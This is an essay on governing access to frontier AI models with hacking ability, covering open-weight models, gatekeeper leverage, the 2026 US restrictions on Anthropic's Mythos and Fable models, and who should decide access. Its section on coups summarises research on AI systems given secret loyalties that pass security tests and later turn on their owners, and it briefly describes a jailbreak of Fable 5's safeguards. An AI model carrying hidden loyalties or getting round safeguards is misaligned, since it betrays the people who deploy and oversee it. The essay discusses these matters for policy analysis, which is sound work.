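Supporters of temporary limits can point to the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found. Blanco reports that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against the most alarming predictions, but it also fits the case for temporary limits, since defenders had nearly five months to prepare. A month is also a short time, and victims seldom know which model an attacker used.

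Critics can point to the break-in at Hugging Face, where safeguards on leading closed models hindered the victim without stopping the attack. Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's model only after the closed models had refused to help. Restrictions also burden developers unevenly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models doesn't yet cover open ones. A company that cooperates may release its model later and to fewer people, and may lose customers to a rival that publishes its weights instead.

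Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos is right that hospitals adapt slowly, but that also limits what they can do with a head start.

Much of the dispute goes away if a limit covers only what a model can do beyond the best model that people can already download. Refusing to help with tasks the downloadable model can do mostly hinders people who obey the rules. Anthropic moved in this direction when it let all Fable 5.1 users search for vulnerabilities, days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, but it kept its restriction on writing attacks. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 could write attacks almost as well as Mythos Preview, so that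 restriction is worth keeping only for attacks that GLM-5.3 can't write.

This rule is harder to apply in biology. AISI warns that its estimates of the gap in hacking don't carry over to other abilities, and society adapts to biological threats more slowly. The White House's DNA screening policy, for example, will take 11 months to come fully into force, longer than any current estimate of the gap in general ability or hacking.

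## Whether limits on access concentrate power

Even a five-month restriction gives someone the power to decide who can use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By late June, the American government had blocked Anthropic's two newest models and was also approving OpenAI's customers. Some critics of restrictions fear this power more than hackers.

### How a gatekeeper gains power

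Whoever decides on access has leverage over the people who need it. Suppose a security firm earns $10 million a year with the best hacking model and would earn $7 million with the best model it can download. Losing access to the best model would cost the firm $3 million a year, so it will accept a lot to keep it. The gatekeeper could charge more, insist on seeing customer data, or tell the firm to drop a rival's product. Even if the gatekeeper demands nothing, the firm will probably hesitate to criticize it in public.

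A gatekeeper's leverage shrinks as the alternatives improve. If a new open-weight model let the firm earn $9.5 million, losing approval would cost it only $500,000. The gatekeeper's power over its customers therefore lasts about as long as its lead over models that anyone can download. Defenders need the same lead to make repairs, so a restriction that gives them a head start also gives the gatekeeper some power.

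A developer that withholds its best model can also still use it, for instance to build the next one. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and its private model makes its researchers 50 percent faster. In a year, it does work that would otherwise have taken 18 months, while its rivals do 12 months' worth, so its lead doubles to 12 months of work at the ordinary pace. If it had sold the model to its rivals, they would have sped up as well and the lead would not have grown.

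The short lag of open-weight models is evidence against any developer already pulling away like this, but a growing lead would appear first in unreleased models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that many proposals for governing AI have overlooked companies' internal use of such models.

### Coups that need few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the worst use of such a lead in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could make that cooperation unnecessary.

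A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots running them pass every security test and later turn against the government that bought them. If a few insiders had sole use of AI that surpasses people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, they could use it to gather power until nobody could stop them.

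This is a forecast about AI more capable than today's, and no army yet depends on robots that could carry out a coup. But exclusive access to strong hacking ability already exists. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. Democracies have long kept secret weapons without suffering coups, but most of those weapons needed a large staff.

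Some of the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose involve sharing access. Developers would let several independent groups use their most capable systems, so that no faction had exclusive access, and governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Developers would also share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power, which would help outsiders notice trouble without giving them access to the models.

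Other remedies limit access or use. Developers would prevent anyone, including senior staff, from secretly altering their models, and would make the models refuse to help stage a coup. Governments would ensure that no single person could direct enough military AI to carry one out. Auditors would search the models for secret loyalties, which would require much deeper access than ordinary customers have.

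These limits apply mainly to powerful insiders, and access is shared with groups that could stop them. Neither the limits nor the sharing requires a developer to publish a dangerous model's weights. If a parliament's staff could use the same hosted model as the president's, they could check a suspicious order or look for tampering in a government system, even if the public could not use the model to write exploits. A limit on public access makes a coup more likely mainly when it leaves one group with sole use of the capability. But the parliament would still depend on the company that hosts the model, and on any official who could order the company to switch it off.

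### The dispute over Mythos

An American official used a similar power in June 2026, after months of friction between the government and Anthropic. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never before given an American company. Dario Amodei had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

In late April, Anthropic wanted to let about 70 more organizations use Mythos Preview, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was concerned about misuse, and also that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing down the government's own use of the model. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington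 has a new Anthropic problem* reports.

Security is a normal reason to restrict a hacking model. The argument about computing would apply just as well to a harmless model, because the concern is that other defenders would compete with the government for a tool it wants. A government that helps decide who gets access can therefore have its own stake in the decision.

On June 2, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on testing advanced models. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government would help select. The NSA director would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order said that nothing in the section on this framework authorized a mandatory license for releasing a model.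 Chatham House says the review period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, national security export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It presumably had no quick way to check each user's citizenship.

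On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A source told Reuters there were more than 100 of them (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. The law didn't require OpenAI to agree, but it had good reason to, because the government had just shut down a rival's best products.

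The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By August, ordinary users also had access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What each side wanted

The administration said it was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse the models. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, partly blamed Amodei for coming to Washington in April and, in Sacks's account, announcing that he had built a cyber weapon. This criticism has some merit, because a company that warns officials about its own product should expect them to take an interest in who buys it.

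Anthropic understood the directive to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic said that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the directive's standard to every developer would stop nearly all releases of leading models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

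Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying all this. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had a factual basis. As of June 12, the government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence. The government may have had secret intelligence that would have changed Stamos's mind, but the public couldn't tell.

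Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers." His company, OpenAI, picks the customers for its strongest hacking models, so he can't object to the practice itself. A better objection is that a government can close off every American supplier at once, while a hospital that OpenAI turns down can still apply to Anthropic or Google. On the other hand, intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign spy service when the AI company doesn't.

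Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected more to how the government decided who got access than to its involvement. She complained that appointees were choosing company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon dispute makes that believable, but OpenAI faced limits too, so punishment probably isn't the full explanation. Fable 5 also stayed offline after Mythos 5 had partly returned, which looked odd because Fable had stronger safeguards. That fits a worry about foreign users, because officials could restrict Mythos to named American organizations, while Fable was for the general public.

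The episode shows how little constrained officials, though it doesn't prove that they abused their power. The Commerce Department cut off hundreds of millions of people from a product with one letter and restored their access 18 days later with another. Critics and customers complained loudly, which may have helped reverse the decision. The department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

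### What happened to allies

Foreign governments had less say than the companies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. When the controls ended, a spokesperson said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Having a second supplier helped, but OpenAI was also subject to the US government.

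At the time, the EU was negotiating a wider technology dialogue with Washington, covering leading AI models, chips and cybersecurity. Its spokesperson said European legislation was "not up for negotiation." The Trump administration dislikes Europe's AI rules, so the EU had reason to worry that Washington might one day ask it to weaken them in exchange for access. An American company could ask a European bank for more money, but it couldn't use trade policy and military alliances to back its demand, as the US government could.

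Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls rather than have Washington impose them. The G7 countries discussed a scheme for giving trusted governments access. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and other countries.

Excluding allies also harms Americans. Many of the people who maintain open-source software live outside the United States, and if they can't use the best tools, American users of that software wait longer for fixes. Chatham House adds that keeping out foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do. The exclusion continued after June, since Anthropic launched the later Mythos 5.1 for American organizations only.

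Some governments have decided to rely less on the United States. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company with an interest in the matter, told Axios that they would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't." If enough governments do this, American officials will lose some of the leverage that made the June directive effective.

### The rules in December 2026

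The United States has no single federal law governing AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026), although many states have passed narrower laws. The federal rules on advanced models are mostly voluntary and partly secret.

The White House finished the testing framework in August but chose not to publish it. People who attended the briefings told reporters what it contained. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. It leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while companies that weren't invited to the later meetings didn't know what the framework contained. It was still unpublished on September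 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

One provision would restrict a developer's private use of its own model during the 30-day review. The company would store the model in a high-security environment, log who used it, and limit its employees' access. These limits are sensible but would come rather late, because officials asked for models as close to release as possible. A company's staff could have been using a model for months before the review began. The government would also have the model during those 30 days, when hardly anyone else did.

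On September 29, six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they promised four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, outside auditors, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

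US officials met the six signatories of the AI accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on December 3 to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have the board committees review their compliance.

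The accord covers whether models behave safely but not who may use them. A company can therefore still choose its customers, and the Commerce Department can still overrule that choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release.

Secret rules can also help the biggest companies. Nolan reports that smaller laboratories fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and that even firms working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model for review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". TechCentral.ie reports that Mark Zuckerberg has argued for close collaboration between leading laboratories and the government over a "rigid process and review timeline".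 Such collaboration might well suit Meta, which officials invite to the meetings, but a small company that isn't invited would be better off with a published timetable.

### Open weights and concentrated computing

The June directive would not have affected open-weight models once people had copies. This is the best argument for such models as a check on power, and the August framework reflects part of it, stating that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thinks the administration is more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of competition from Chinese models.

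Publishing a model's weights removes a gatekeeper's power to cut people off, but it doesn't redistribute computing power, about two-thirds of which belongs to five companies. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose everyone else's models get half as much useful work out of each chip as the five companies' models do. Everyone else then does one unit of work for every four that the five companies do, or 20 percent of the total. If the five published their best models and everyone else could run them equally well, that share would rise to 33 percent. That is a real gain, but the five companies would still do twice as much work as everyone else combined.

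The calculation treats owning chips as the same as using them, although the big companies rent many of theirs to other people. In ordinary times renting spreads the benefits widely, but in a serious conflict the owners could stop renting, or a government could order them to stop.

Open weights therefore protect people better against being cut off from AI than against a rival with overwhelming resources. They would help a newspaper that had lost access to a hosted model after criticizing the government, but would do much less against a group that had seized most of the data centers. Governments would need to prevent such a seizure by limiting who can own or command so much computing power, and those limits would work whether or not anyone published the models.

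For dangerous capabilities, giving several accountable institutions supervised access would spread power with less risk than publishing the weights.

### Who should decide

If somebody has to control access to the most dangerous capabilities, there are several candidates. The judgments in the table are rough and describe typical cases.

| Gatekeeper | Expertise | Accountability | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
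| Company | Highest on its own models | To owners and customers | High: commercial interest, and it can use the model itself |
| Company board | Depends on what staff report | To whoever elects the directors | Moderate: a founder may be able to replace them |
| Executive | Strong on threats, uneven on models | To voters and courts, less so when it acts in secret | Highest: it also commands the police and army |
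| Legislature | Low without technical staff | To voters, with public debate | Lower: many members must agree, but companies can lobby them |
| International body | Could draw on many countries | To governments, including undemocratic ones | Low while it can't enforce its decisions |

Companies know their models best and can act within hours. They can also restrain a government, as Anthropic tried to when it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, objected that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shouldn't have sole power over what the military does. He has a point, since nobody elected Amodei, but a president who wanted to misuse AI would make the same complaint. Chatham House reports that a presidential directive of June 5 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.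 That removes one of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues would want in such contracts, unless Congress puts equivalent limits into law.

eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* describes Meta's plan to give its independent directors authority over safety criteria. This is better than leaving the criteria to the managers who want to ship the product, because a board can slow down a chief executive who is in a hurry. But Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect those directors, so they can resist him only as long as he lets them keep their seats. They also owe their duties to the company, and a foreign hospital harmed by Meta's model would have no say in choosing them.

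The executive has intelligence about attackers that no company has, but its technical expertise is less consistent. The American body that tests AI models gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The NSA has far more money, but much of what it learns is secret. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Even voters who think Trump is strong and smart would have to trust every later president with the same power.

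Congress is too slow to approve customers one at a time, but it could write the criteria and have a civilian agency apply them in public, as Trahan wants. It could also let the executive act in an emergency, provided any order came with written reasons and expired after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, the June 12 directive would have lapsed on June 26 unless Commerce had shown a judge its evidence. The government could still have kept its intelligence secret, since judges already review classified material in private.

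That would do little for Europeans, who can't vote for Congress. Britain has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and incidents; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and be kept from "bad actors". Burnham has also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would help governments that can't test models themselves.

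The compact might make gatekeepers more open about what they know, but as proposed it doesn't settle which countries get access to a restricted model. It also depends on the United States, whose president sees no need for international guardrails. Two or three more generations of open-weight models will probably appear before the summit. Allies that want dependable access before then will have to bargain with Washington, pay for models of their own, or use models they can download, and many of the best of those are Chinese.
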